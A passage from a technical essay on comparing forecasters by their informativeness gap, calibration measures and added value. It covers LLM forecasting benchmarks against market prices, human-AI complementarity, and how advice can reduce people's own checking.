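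By the same reasoning, the coarse advisor is a safer choice than the specialist for unknown users, since its worst shortfall is 0.06 and the specialist's is 0.10. The specialist has the better Brier score, which averages over all thresholds, whereas the worst shortfall comes from the single threshold where an advisor does worst. Someone choosing an advisor for a wide mix of users has good reason to prefer the average. The worst case is more relevant for a single unknown user who would be badly harmed by a large shortfall, though it may come from a decision that nobody actually faces.

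Any knowledge of the users can reduce this problem, because the chooser can then take the maximum over only the plausible thresholds. For example, if all the users' thresholds are between 30% and 40%, the curves cross in that range and neither advisor is better for everyone. But the specialist's largest advantage there is 0.06 and the coarse advisor's is 0.02, so the specialist becomes the safer choice.

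Feng and Tang also prove that the gap is a relaxed form of the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance one must move the forecasts in one set to turn them into another. In the relaxed form, movements from the same forecast in opposite directions cancel out. The specialist's forecasts can be turned into the coarse advisor's in two steps. Moving the 0% forecasts to 30% and the 100% forecasts to 70% adds 0.1 × 0.3 twice, or 0.06. Moving half of the 50% forecasts to 30% and half to 70% adds nothing, because the movements cancel. The total, 0.06, is the specialist's gap over the coarse advisor. The ordinary distance also counts the second step, so it is 0.22. It is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which advisor has the advantage.

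### Advisors that are only nearly calibrated

No real advisor is perfectly calibrated. For a miscalibrated one, Feng and Tang assume that users take the forecasts at face value, and they adjust the curve for what then happens:

A(t) = E[(t − p)⁺ + (p − y) × 1{p ≤ t}],

where 1{p ≤ t} is 1 if the forecast is t or lower and 0 otherwise. If the advisor is calibrated, the second part averages to zero and this is the ordinary curve. In general, the two parts add up to t − y for forecasts of t or lower and to zero for the rest. A(t) is therefore what the user really saves by not acting on those forecasts, whatever the advisor claimed. The gap is again twice the largest difference between the two advisors' curves.

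Suppose the coarse advisor becomes slightly overconfident, giving forecasts of 28% and 72% when the true rates are still 30% and 70%. Users with thresholds between 28% and 30% now fail to act when they should. The specialist's gap over this advisor rises from 0.06 to 0.076, while the gap in the other direction stays at 0.10.

Feng and Tang prove that the gap is at most what it would be if both sets of forecasts were calibrated, plus the two advisors' expected calibration errors. Here the limit is 0.056 + 0.02 = 0.076, which the example just reaches. With calibration errors of 0.01 or 0.02, an advantage of 0.10 is safe, but one of 0.02 could disappear.

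A slightly miscalibrated advisor can be better for everyone than a calibrated one. Feng and Tang give an example in which it rains on half of all days and the calibrated advisor always forecasts 50%. The other advisor forecasts 0% or 100% on about 99 days in 100 and is always right on those days. On the remaining days, it forecasts 49% when the chance is 51%, or the reverse. These errors can mislead only users with thresholds between 49% and 51%, who lose very little from them and gain far more from the correct forecasts on the other days.

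Feng and Tang's next example is meant to show that an advisor miscalibrated at the extremes loses this advantage. The advisor forecasts 1% on every dry day and 99% on every wet one, and they write that some users would do better with the constant advisor. This is wrong by their own formula. The forecasts are too cautious, but everyone with a threshold between 1% and 99% makes perfect decisions, and a user with a threshold below 1% acts every day, as they would on a constant 50%.

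The point does hold for an overconfident advisor. Suppose the advisor says 0% when the chance of rain is 1%, and 100% when it is 99%. Someone who can pay $1 to avoid a loss of $1,000 should always pay, but if they trust this advisor, they go unprotected on half of all days and lose an average of $10 on each of those days. The constant advisor's gap over the overconfident one is only 0.01, because the normalisation limits the stakes and the overconfident advisor is rarely wrong.

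### U-calibration and calibration decision loss

Two earlier measures are special cases of the gap. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) considered a forecaster who doesn't know what its users want. Their measure, U-calibration, is the most that any user could have gained by ignoring the forecasts and relying on the base rate. In Feng and Tang's terms, it is the constant advisor's gap over the advisor being tested. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all users have low regret if and only if U-calibration is low, and that tuning forecasts to a single score, such as the Brier score, can't guarantee this.

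Hu and Wu proposed a stricter comparison in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024). Their calibration decision loss is the most that any user could gain by switching from the original advisor to a recalibrated one, which replaces each forecast with the true rate for the cases that received it. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) explains the same measure through swap regret, which is how much a user could have gained by consistently replacing the action taken at each forecast with a better one. If the calibration decision loss is low, every user therefore loses little by acting on the forecasts as given. Hu and Wu showed that this loss is at most twice the expected calibration error.

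U-calibration and calibration decision loss differ for the weather advisor that confuses 49% and 51%. No user would do better by relying on the base rate instead, so its U-calibration is zero. Correcting its forecasts would help a few users slightly, so its calibration decision loss is 0.0002. For an advisor that knows nothing and announces 10% or 90% at random, both measures are 0.40.

For every calibrated advisor, however, both are zero, so ranking calibrated advisors requires the more general gap, which can compare any two.

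### Why rounding can matter

An evaluator might want a measure that is small when the gap is small (completeness), is not small when the gap is large (soundness), and barely changes when the forecasts barely change (continuity). Feng and Tang prove that no measure has all three of these properties.

The proof needs only two advisors for an event with a base rate of 50%. One always says 50%. The other says 50.1% half the time and 49.9% otherwise, but the event never happens after the higher forecast and always happens after the lower one. A user who bets on whichever outcome seems likelier will lose every time with the second advisor and half the time with the first. The gap of the first over the second is therefore about 0.5, and it stays there if we replace the 0.1 points with any smaller positive amount. As that amount shrinks, the two sets of forecasts become almost identical, so a continuous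 measure must assign this comparison nearly the same value as a comparison of the constant advisor with itself, where the gap is zero. But a complete and sound measure must assign the two comparisons clearly different values.

The informativeness gap is not continuous in general. This is a drawback when advisors are miscalibrated, because rounding a forecast can move it across a user's threshold. Between calibrated advisors, the gap is at most the earth mover's distance between their forecasts, so small changes to the forecasts that preserve calibration change the gap only slightly.

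An evaluator can estimate the gap using only a record of each advisor's forecasts and the outcomes. The evaluator replaces the averages in A(t) with averages over the record and finds the threshold with the largest difference. Halving the error takes about four times as many cases. Chance inflates the largest difference, so two equally good advisors will usually appear to have small gaps over each other.

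### Four language models on rain and Bitcoin

Feng and Tang tested the gap on GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and several were cheap versions even then. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the experiments are more useful as a test of the measure than as evidence about current forecasters.

The models forecast ten kinds of event. Two were about rain, either on one day or on two days running. The other eight were about whether the price of Bitcoin would rise by a given amount in a day. These amounts ranged from $100 to $3,000 in dollars, or from 0.5% to 4% in percentage terms. For rain, the models received five weather readings and an instruction to use no other knowledge. The four models form six pairs, so the ten kinds of event gave 60 comparisons.

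Exact rankings were rare, meaning that one model was seldom at least as good as the other for everyone. Feng and Tang then called a pair comparable if the smaller of its two gaps was no more than some tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.05, over 80% of pairs were comparable, and at 0.1 nearly all were. In almost 60% of pairs, one gap was at most 0.1 and the other was larger, so one model was clearly preferable. At a tolerance of 0.05, the fine advisor and the specialist are comparable, but the coarse advisor and the specialist are not.

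These tolerances are large compared with the gaps that are possible. With a base rate of 50%, the perfect advisor's gap over the constant one is only 0.5. The rarest Bitcoin event happened on about 6% of days, which reduces that gap to 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.11. A tolerance of 0.1 is nearly as large. Most pairs were therefore found to be comparable partly because only small gaps are possible for rare events.

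The gap was more informative for individual pairs. In the one-day rain task, Gemini had the better Brier score, 0.232 to 0.252, and Qwen had the slightly better expected calibration error, 0.358 to 0.365. Gemini's gap over Qwen was 0.215, while Qwen's gap over Gemini was 0.082. Gemini's lead was largest at a threshold of 65%, where 82% of its forecasts were on the same side of the threshold as the true rate, compared with 60% of Qwen's. Qwen's lead was largest at 23%. Feng and Tang conclude that the gap favours Gemini. That is reasonable when the user's threshold is unknown, but someone with a threshold near 23% would still be better off with Qwen.

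In forecasting whether Bitcoin would rise by at least $100, GPT-4o mini and Gemini had almost the same Brier score, at 0.283 and 0.284, and almost the same calibration error. Gemini's gap over GPT-4o mini was 0.118, and GPT-4o mini's gap over Gemini was 0.042. The price record covers only about 400 days, so the smaller gap may be mostly due to chance.

None of these models was a good advisor. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than Qwen's score on rain and both models' scores on Bitcoin. Calibration errors were as high as 0.36, so the gaps between the models' scores reflect miscalibration as well as differences in knowledge. The model with the better score is safer to take at face value, but the ranking might change if a user first corrected the forecasts using the models' track records.

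Correcting the forecasts can also leave a user worse off. Feng and Tang applied six common recalibration methods to each of the 40 combinations of model and event, using 45% of the data to fit the correction and the rest to test it. They then measured the gap of the original forecasts over the corrected ones, which is the most a user could lose from the correction. That loss exceeded 0.05 in nearly half of the combinations with temperature scaling and in roughly 30% with histogram binning. Scaling-binning, which fits a smooth correction and then groups the results, did the least harm.

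Replacing every forecast with its true rate could never make a user worse off, so the harm comes from corrections that are too rigid or that fit the sample too closely. Temperature scaling has a single adjustable number, which pulls all forecasts towards 50% or pushes them all away from it. If an advisor is overconfident only in its high forecasts, improving those will make the low ones worse. The user could reverse this correction, so it loses no information. Histogram binning, however, gives all forecasts in a bin the same value, which is a garbling that a user who sees only the new forecasts can't undo.

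Feng and Tang also tried penalising the correction during fitting if it increased the gap. This reduced the harm most clearly for temperature scaling. The improvement was smaller for Platt scaling, which has two adjustable numbers, and for scaling-binning, where the penalty affected the smooth correction but not the grouping that followed.

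## Advice to someone who already has information

Until now, the user has known only the base rate. Most people who seek advice know more than that. A doctor has already examined the patient, and an investor can look up the market price. They should choose the advisor that adds most to what they know, which may not be the one with the best record. If v(S) is the value of information from a source S, the value that advice A adds to a user's own evidence H is

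v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H),

where v(A, H) is the value of deciding with both.

Suppose a user already receives the coarse advisor's forecasts, which have a Brier score of 0.21, and can add one more advisor. Suppose too that the fine advisor's forecasts contain all the information in the coarse ones, as in the section on Blackwell's theorem, where the assistant made coarse forecasts out of fine ones. The user can then switch to the fine forecasts, for a Brier score of 0.170. The specialist is certain in only a fifth of cases. If those cases include a fifth of the events and a fifth of the non-events at each coarse forecast, adding the specialist makes the squared error zero in those cases and leaves it averaging 0.21 in the rest. The score is then 0.8 × 0.21 = 0.168, so the specialist is the better second advisor, although its score on its own is worse than the fine advisor's.

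| Second advisor | Brier score alone | Brier score with the coarse forecast | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the coarse advisor | 0.21 | 0.210 | 0 |
| Another coarse advisor, independent errors | 0.21 | 0.181 | 0.029 |
| Fine, knowing all the coarse advisor knows | 0.17 | 0.170 | 0.040 |
| Specialist, certain cases spread evenly | 0.20 | 0.168 | 0.042 |
| Fine, independent errors | 0.17 | 0.147 | 0.063 |

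The two fine advisors in the table have identical records, and so do the two coarse ones. The advisors in each pair differ only in how their errors relate to those of the advisor the user already has, which separate records can't show.

The specialist's Brier score is only slightly better than the first fine advisor's, but its advantage is larger for some users. The next table shows how much each advisor adds at different decision thresholds.

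| Threshold | Coarse forecast alone | Fine adds | Specialist adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.03 |

For a user with a decision threshold of 0.5, the fine advisor alone is worth twice as much as the specialist, but it adds nothing if the user already has the coarse advisor's forecast. When the coarse advisor forecasts 30%, the fine advisor forecasts 10% or 50%, and neither gives the user a reason to act differently. The specialist sometimes forecasts 100% in those cases, and then the user should act.

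Advice can also be worth more to someone with evidence than to someone without. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones, and their errors are independent. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment, so either advisor could be worthless alone. If both flag the same patient, the chance rises to 83%.

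*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most extreme case. Two sources each report the result of a different coin toss, and the event happens if the results differ. Either report is useless alone, but together they show whether the event happens. The user has to hear the actual results, though. If each source reported only its probability for the event, both would always give 50% and the user would learn nothing.

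When two advisors are equally good, a user may gain from their disagreements. Cheng and Börgers (2024), in *Diversity, Disagreement, and Information Aggregation*, hold the quality of each of two experts fixed and compare the ways their signals can be related. Two copies of the coarse advisor never disagree, and together score 0.21. Two advisors of the same quality with independent errors disagree in 42% of cases, and their combined score improves to 0.181. If they were never wrong in the same case, they would disagree in 60% of cases and score 0.15, because the user could be certain whenever they agreed.

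### Better whatever else the user knows

Blackwell's order compares sources for users who have no other information. *Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) shows when one source is better for every user, regardless of payoffs and of what else the user knows. This holds exactly when each of its signals reveals either the truth or which signal the other source gave, possibly with more detail. The paper calls this condition reveal-or-refine.

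An ordinary table of signal probabilities isn't enough to check the condition, because the table doesn't show how the two sources are related. Whitmeyer and Williams (2024), in *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*, describe the usual remedy, which is to add a random number between 0 and 1 and have each source's signal depend only on that number and the state of the world. Each signal is then a set of pairs, each made up of a state and a number. The condition requires every signal of the better source either to be possible in only one state or to lie entirely inside one signal of the other source.

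One direction of the proof is simple. A user of the better source either knows the truth, in which case no other information could help, or knows everything a user of the other source would know and can make the same choice.

The fine advisor fails this test against the coarse one, even though it is better in Blackwell's order. The assistant tossed a coin to turn each 50% forecast into 30% or 70%, so someone who hears 50% doesn't know what the coarse forecast was. Suppose a user has a note for every case. If the coin was tossed, the note records whether it was right, meaning that it gave 70% to an event that happened or 30% to one that didn't. Otherwise the note is blank. The note is useless alone or with the fine forecast, because the coin is right half the time whether or not the event happens. But with the coarse forecast, the note reveals the outcome whenever the coin was tossed, and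 a blank note shows that 30% was originally 10% or that 70% was originally 90%. This user gets a Brier score of 0.045 with the coarse advisor and 0.17 with the fine one.

Hardly anyone has such a note, so the example is a weak reason to prefer the coarse advisor in practice. But it does show how strict the conditions are for a ranking to hold for everybody. The fine advisor would meet them if it used two labels for its 50% forecasts, one for when the coarse advisor says 30% and one for when it says 70%. Its record would stay the same. In *Information Hierarchies*, Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2022) show that two sources ranked by Blackwell's order can always be related in this way, but this does not extend to larger collections of sources.

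A more practical way to satisfy the condition is to include the other advisor's forecast. For example, a service could report 0% or 100% when the specialist is certain and repeat the coarse forecast otherwise. It would satisfy the condition against both the coarse advisor and the specialist. It can leave out the coarse forecast when it reports a certainty because the user then has nothing left to learn.

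Whitmeyer and Williams extend the condition to advice that arrives over time, such as a year's subscription to the *Financial Times* or *The Wall Street Journal* for a reader who also hears news from friends and television. One subscription is better for every such reader only if it meets the condition in every period.

Without the condition, a user may do better to hear the less informative source first. This medical case is based on an example that Whitmeyer and Williams adapt. A patient has an 80% chance of a disease, and surgery is worthwhile only above about 91%. Two independent tests are right 75% and 67% of the time. Only two positive results justify surgery, so a doctor can stop after one negative result but must wait for the second test after a positive one, and waiting has a small drawback. The better test comes back positive for 65% of patients and the weaker one for 60%. Each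 patient gets the same treatment whichever test comes first, but fewer have to wait if the doctor starts with the weaker one.

### People working with an AI

Amin and colleagues apply the idea of added value to people who receive advice from an AI. They show that, for the Brier score and similar measures, the improvement over the human alone equals the AI's added value minus a penalty for using its advice badly. If the penalty is larger than the added value, the human does worse with the AI than alone.

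They study correlation neglect, the error of treating two sources as independent when the sources share evidence. For example, a user who already has the coarse forecast might unknowingly receive an exact copy. Two independent forecasts of 70% would justify a probability of about 84%, so the user believes 84% when the true rate is still 70%. This worsens the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.231.

Their model describes a more gradual overlap. The person and the AI estimate an unknown quantity, each by averaging a number of equally reliable clues, and λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Write τ₀, τ_H and τ_A for the precision (one over the variance) of the starting information, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence. A person who ignores the overlap has an expected squared error of

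1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The first term is the error if the evidence were independent, and the second is the error added by the overlap. If all three precisions are 1, the person and the AI each have an error of 0.5 on their own.

| Share of the AI's clues the person already has | Error with the best use of both | Error if the person ignores the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 |
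| Half | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Three quarters | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| All | 0.500 | 0.556 |

With an overlap of three quarters, the AI still provides new information, but a person who counts the shared evidence twice loses all the benefit of it. In general, if the overlap is below half, even a weak AI helps a person who makes this mistake. Above half, the AI helps such a person only if its precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

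Amin and colleagues use the term complementarity for a pair that beats both the person and the AI working alone. In their model, a strong enough AI does better without the person. With an overlap of half and the other precisions at 1, this happens once the AI's precision passes about 1.4. They call automation "ultimately unavoidable" if the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. The second condition matters more, because a person who allowed for the overlap would never make the AI's estimate worse. They report no measurements of λ in any real occupation.

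Guo and colleagues estimate an AI's added value from a record of people's decisions, the AI's predictions and the outcomes. One statistical model predicts the outcome from the human decisions alone, and another uses the AI's predictions as well. The AI's added value is the difference in payoff between the best choices based on the two models. The method assumes that any information people use will show up in their decisions. But most of the evidence behind a yes-or-no decision can't be recovered from the decision itself, so the method can exaggerate how much of the AI's information is new to people.

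The researchers tested the method on 421 people who guessed the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, before and after seeing an AI's estimate. They disguised two of the six facts about each house so that people couldn't interpret them. One AI used all six facts, with noise added to reduce its accuracy, and the other used only the four that people could understand. Both AIs had average errors of about 14%, but the first could add more to what people already knew, reducing error by 4.6 percentage points compared with 2.0 for the second.

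Guo and colleagues report that people improved more with the AI that had more to add, but that AI was clearly ahead only when the display highlighted the facts that gave it information beyond people's own guesses. In that condition, people's errors fell by 6.9 points with that AI and 5.3 with the other. With no explanation of the AI's estimates, the other AI did slightly better, 6.3 against 6.0. Averaged over all conditions, errors fell by 6.2 points with the AI that had more to add and 6.0 with the other, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.555). Added value measures the information available to a user, and these participants needed help to find it.

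An earlier set of 34,783 judgements about art, sarcasm, cities and census data shows a similar pattern. By Guo and colleagues' figures, AI advice reduced people's squared error by between an eighth and just over a third of the advice's estimated added value. The two tasks with the most added value also had the largest improvements, but of the other two, the one with more added value had the smaller improvement.

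A third application compared five image models for detecting heart problems in chest X-rays, using blood tests as the truth. Each model captured at least a fifth of the total available information that the radiologists' reports had left unused. One model added the most at every decision threshold, so it was the best addition to the reports for every user. The size of these gains is less certain, because software had reduced each radiologist's written report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain".

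### Forecasters who can see the market price

Market prices are useful for studying added value on a large scale because they give forecasters and users the same starting evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on 500 questions every two weeks. Half the questions come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where crowds have already estimated the probability of the event. On the main leaderboard, the prompt for these questions includes the crowd's estimate from about ten days before the forecasts are due.

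An AI that is given the market price can forecast well by repeating it. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that forecasts from GPT-4.5, the top language model on market questions, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received, and that 26 of the 122 forecasts were identical to them. Such forecasts are useful to someone who can't see the market, but someone who already knows the price learns almost nothing from them.

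Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the benchmark's entries with the market using 423,396 forecasts on questions that had resolved by 11 August 2026. Of the 527 entries with enough questions to test, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. None scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

The AI system from the company Cassi and the median superforecaster forecast came close, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's. Each result would be significant if tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had named both before the analysis. That argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024. Cassi drew attention by doing well on this same leaderboard, so the analysis partly tests it on the results that made it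 stand out.

Dominus describes the 442 entries as losing to the price they were shown, but the test compares them with the price on the day the forecasts were due, about ten days later. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched or beaten the price in their prompts. The Institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price because systems on this leaderboard have tools and could look it up. On the published leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries (75%) scored no better than they would have by copying the older price.

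A forecaster can easily lose information it has been given, as the Institute's baseline models did. The leaderboard converts Brier scores to an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which a constant forecast of 50% gets 50 and a perfect forecaster gets 100. These models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price as their forecast.

The Institute's July 2026 report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, is consistent with all this, because an AI can match superforecasters without either of them demonstrably beating the market. The report compares AI systems with superforecasters and finds no significant difference for the leading systems, with p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's.

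The Institute adds that its last superforecaster data date from 2024 and that the statistical adjustment linking them to newer entries becomes less reliable over time. It also says the results suggest parity more than an AI lead. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the human forecasts are old. Good Judgment has a stake in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

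Even a forecaster that scores worse than the price may add information to it. In the first table, the coarse advisor scores worse than the fine one, but if their errors are independent, combining them gives a Brier score of 0.147, compared with 0.17 for the fine advisor alone. The count of 442 therefore shows that most entries would be poor replacements for the price, but not whether they would be useful alongside it.

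*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a group that develops forecasting systems, tests this more directly. It predicts outcomes from the market price alone, then adds the forecasts and measures how much the fit improves. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, language models added about 0.0014 bits, and this amount did not rise between 2024 and 2026. Superforecasters added about 0.13 bits, roughly what the coarse advisor adds to the base rate.

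The human figure comes from one round, with 23 people and 56 questions, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The low figure for AI comes from many more forecasts, but it covers only the benchmark's standard runs of each model up to May 2026. Systems that did their own research seemed to add slightly more.

The preprint also proves that subtracting the market's Brier score from every system's cannot change their order if they all answered the same questions. A leaderboard of "edge over the market" therefore still favours the system that copies the price best. Measuring added information avoids this problem, but the estimates are too noisy to rank individual systems. When the researchers split the questions in half at random, the reliability of the rankings was only 0.09 for added information, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score.

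Users can still look for advice on questions where the market price is far from 0% and 100%. Dominus found that half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. The average entry did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%.

### When to adopt an expert's probability

Someone who consults an advisor can combine the forecast with their own evidence, or they can drop their own estimate and adopt the advisor's. Philosophers call the second option deference. A calibrated record is enough to justify it for a user who knows only the base rate. A user with evidence H needs the forecasts to be right among the cases that share that evidence:

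P(event | forecast = p and H) = p.

A user who has the coarse forecast can adopt the fine advisor's probability if the fine advisor already has the coarse advisor's information. If the two advisors' errors are independent, a fine forecast of 90% implies a probability of about 95% when the coarse forecast is 70%, and about 79% when it is 30%. The user should adopt the specialist's forecast when it is 0% or 100%, but keep the coarse forecast when the specialist's is 50%, because the coarse forecast is then more informative.

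The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished experts who have more information than you from experts who are better at judging what information means. If an expert of the first kind knows everything you know, you can adopt their probability unchanged. An expert of the second kind may lack some of your evidence, so you should adopt the probability they would give after hearing it. You can get this probability from an advisor by sharing what you know before asking for a forecast.

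The simplest rule of deference is to match the expert's probabilities, but this fails for experts who are unsure of their own judgement. Suppose you learn what such an expert's probabilities are. You are then certain what they are and the expert isn't, so you can't share all the expert's opinions. The usual repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning the same thing. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) object that the revised rule is too weak, because it lets you count as deferring to someone you expect to be misleading.

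They propose a rule between the two, called Total Trust. For any quantity X and any level t, if you learn only that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, your estimate should also be at least t. For example, if you learn only that the expert puts the chance of rain at 70% or more, you should also put it at 70% or more. The rule applies to the chance of no rain as well, so it also limits how high your probability of rain can be when the expert's is low.

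Dorst and colleagues prove that you trust an expert in this sense exactly when, for every decision, you expect to do at least as well by letting the expert's opinions decide as by choosing for yourself. Such trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert to be at least as accurate as you are on every reasonable measure of accuracy. You can trust an expert this way without adopting its probability as your own. For example, a user who knew only the base rate could let the previous section's overcautious weather advisor make any decision, but a user who also knew the advisor's record would be certain of rain whenever it said 99%.

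The user with the coarse forecast shouldn't take the specialist's forecasts at face value. When the coarse advisor forecasts 30%, the specialist forecasts 50% or more in 86% of cases, but the event happens in only about 35% of those cases. At a decision threshold of 0.5, this user gains 0.10 per case by using the coarse forecast alone, 0.05 by letting the specialist decide, and 0.13 by using both forecasts.

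## When better-informed advice leads to worse decisions

Blackwell's theorem ranks advisors by how much they help a user who reads every forecast correctly and takes the best action. Many users misread forecasts, and for them a more refined advisor can be worse than a less refined one. Good advice can also worsen the decisions of a user who makes no mistakes, because it can lead them to stop checking for themselves.

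### Users who overreact or underreact

Suppose a user with a decision threshold of 0.8 treats the coarse advisor's 70% as 85%. The user then acts in half of all cases and loses an average of 0.10 each time, which is 0.05 per case over all cases. Without advice, the user would have relied on the base rate of 50%, done nothing and lost nothing. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) points out that an overreacting user can lose any amount this way if the stakes are high enough.

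Underreaction is less harmful, because a user who moves only part of the way from the base rate to the forecast never does worse on average with advice than without it. But such a user can do worse with a better-informed advisor than with a less informed one. In Whitmeyer's example, an event has a base rate of 50%, and acting gains 20 if it happens and loses 30 if it does not, so acting is worthwhile only if the probability is above 60%. The user always moves halfway from 50% to the forecast.

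| Advisor | Forecasts | What the user believes | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less refined | 0% in a third of cases, 75% in the rest | 25%, 62.5% | 5 |
| More refined | 0%, 62.5% and 87.5%, a third each | 25%, 56.25%, 68.75% | 4.58 |

The more refined advisor splits the 75% forecasts into 62.5% and 87.5%. Both are above the threshold, so a user who took the forecasts at face value would act on both and earn 5 with either advisor. The underreacting user ignores the 62.5% forecasts and misses a small gain.

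Whitmeyer considers users who always distort the correct probability in the same way. He proves that Bayes' rule is the only such updating rule under which a more refined advisor is never worse for the user and is always strictly better in some decision. For yes-or-no events, a few other rules meet the first condition, such as treating every forecast above 95% as 95% and every forecast below 5% as 5%. For the remaining rules, the theorem shows that a more refined advisor does harm in some decision, but not that such decisions are common.

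### Advice that stops people checking

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study users who read advice perfectly and then decide how much further checking to do. For example, a doctor sees an AI's risk score, chooses which tests to order, and then decides whether to treat. Checking takes more effort the more it reduces the doctor's uncertainty. The doctor maximises the payoff of the final decision minus the effort of checking. But Chen and colleagues judge the outcome by the decision's payoff alone, which we can call the decision's quality, because they argue that the effort often falls on the decision maker privately and is hard for anyone else to observe.

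If a decision depends on only two possible states, advice never lowers the decision's average quality. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and checking takes just enough effort that the user checks only while the probability of one state is between 20% and 80%. Without advice, the user starts at 50%, checks until reaching 20% or 80%, and is right 80% of the time. With the coarse advisor, the user starts at 30% or 70% and needs less checking, but is still right 80% of the time. With the fine advisor, the user starts at 10% or 90% in half of all cases and doesn't check those. The user is right in 90% of them and 80% of the others, or 85% overall.

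The general proof uses the value function V, which gives the user's expected payoff at each probability. Decision quality equals V wherever the user does not check. Checking moves the probability to one of two stopping points, so average quality then lies on the straight line between V's values at those points. V is convex, and replacing part of a convex curve with such a line leaves it convex. Jensen's inequality therefore applies, as it did for a user who could not check. The result holds for any number of actions, any payoffs and any cost of this general form, which measures the fall in uncertainty.

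The guarantee fails when there are three states. In Chen and colleagues' example, a doctor decides whether to treat three kinds of patients. Not treating always has a payoff of 0. Checking carries a penalty equal to the reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.

| Patient | Share | Payoff from treatment | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 30% | 1 | 44.5% | 0% |
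| Treatment unsafe | 60% | −3 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Severe | 10% | 3 | 85.6% | 100% |

Treating everyone would pay 0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3 = −1.2 on average, so a doctor who could not check would treat nobody. Without AI, the doctor orders checks that lead to the treatment rates in the fourth column. The quality of the decisions is then

0.3 × 0.445 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.014 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.856 × 3 ≈ 0.364.

The checks cost 0.244, leaving the doctor with 0.120.

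Now an AI tells the doctor whether each patient is severe, and is always right. The doctor treats the severe patients, which yields 0.1 × 3 = 0.300. Of the remaining patients, one third are low risk and two thirds would be harmed by treatment. Telling them apart completely would gain 0.33 per patient, which is less than the 0.64 burden of checking, and easier, less reliable checks are not worthwhile either. The doctor therefore stops checking and treats none of them. Better care of severe patients adds 0.043, but the doctor loses 0.107 by no longer finding low-risk patients who would benefit. Quality falls 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300.

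The AI in this example is a perfect advisor on a yes-or-no question. The guarantee for two states does not apply here because the decision also depends on whether the other patients can safely have the treatment. An evaluator therefore needs to count the states that matter to the decision, which may outnumber the outcomes in the forecast.

The doctor is better off with the AI (0.300) than without it (0.120). Chen and colleagues prove that this always holds when checking costs are based on entropy, because the doctor could repeat the original checks after hearing the advice, and they would cost no more on average than before. Other cost rules lack this property. With a quadratic measure of uncertainty and a different AI signal, decision quality falls from 1.11 to 0.86 and the doctor's net payoff from 0.63 to 0.50. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because the advice changes the cost of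 later checks.

More informative advice can make quality fall at first and then rise. Suppose the AI reports whether the patient is severe in a random share of cases and gives no information in the rest. As that share grows from 0 to 100%, quality falls steadily from 0.364 to 0.300. If the AI then also names the patient's exact type in a growing share of cases, quality rises steadily to 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.600, passing its original level when the AI names the type in about 21% of cases. Each step makes the advice more informative in the Blackwell order, since the AI could recreate its earlier advice by withholding information. Quality falls at first because the advice discourages checking without providing everything the checks would have found, and it rises once the advice reveals enough to make them unnecessary. Chen and colleagues prove that such a path exists whenever some signal lowers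 quality, though other ways of making the advice more informative may avoid the fall.

Advice can also change what a user checks for, instead of stopping the checking. In another example, a user sorts cases into four categories. Correctly identifying a case is worth 30 in three of them and 5 in the fourth, which is routine. The AI's advice makes the routine category seem likelier in most cases, and the user checks less carefully for the important ones. Quality falls by only 0.6%. With entropy costs, this problem cannot arise when there are three categories or when all categories are worth the same. These examples are constructed, so they don't show how often advice has this effect in practice or how large the effect usually is.

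### Whether people recognise informative advice

Laboratory experiments suggest that people often choose the wrong source even when they know how reliable each one is. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) had people choose between two sources with opposite biases, then guess which of two states was true. Many chose the less useful source, most often by consistently picking the one biased towards what they already believed. Llorente-Saguer, Oliveros and Zultan (2023), in *Beyond Value*, found that people preferred sources equally reliable in both states and overestimated how useful those sources were.

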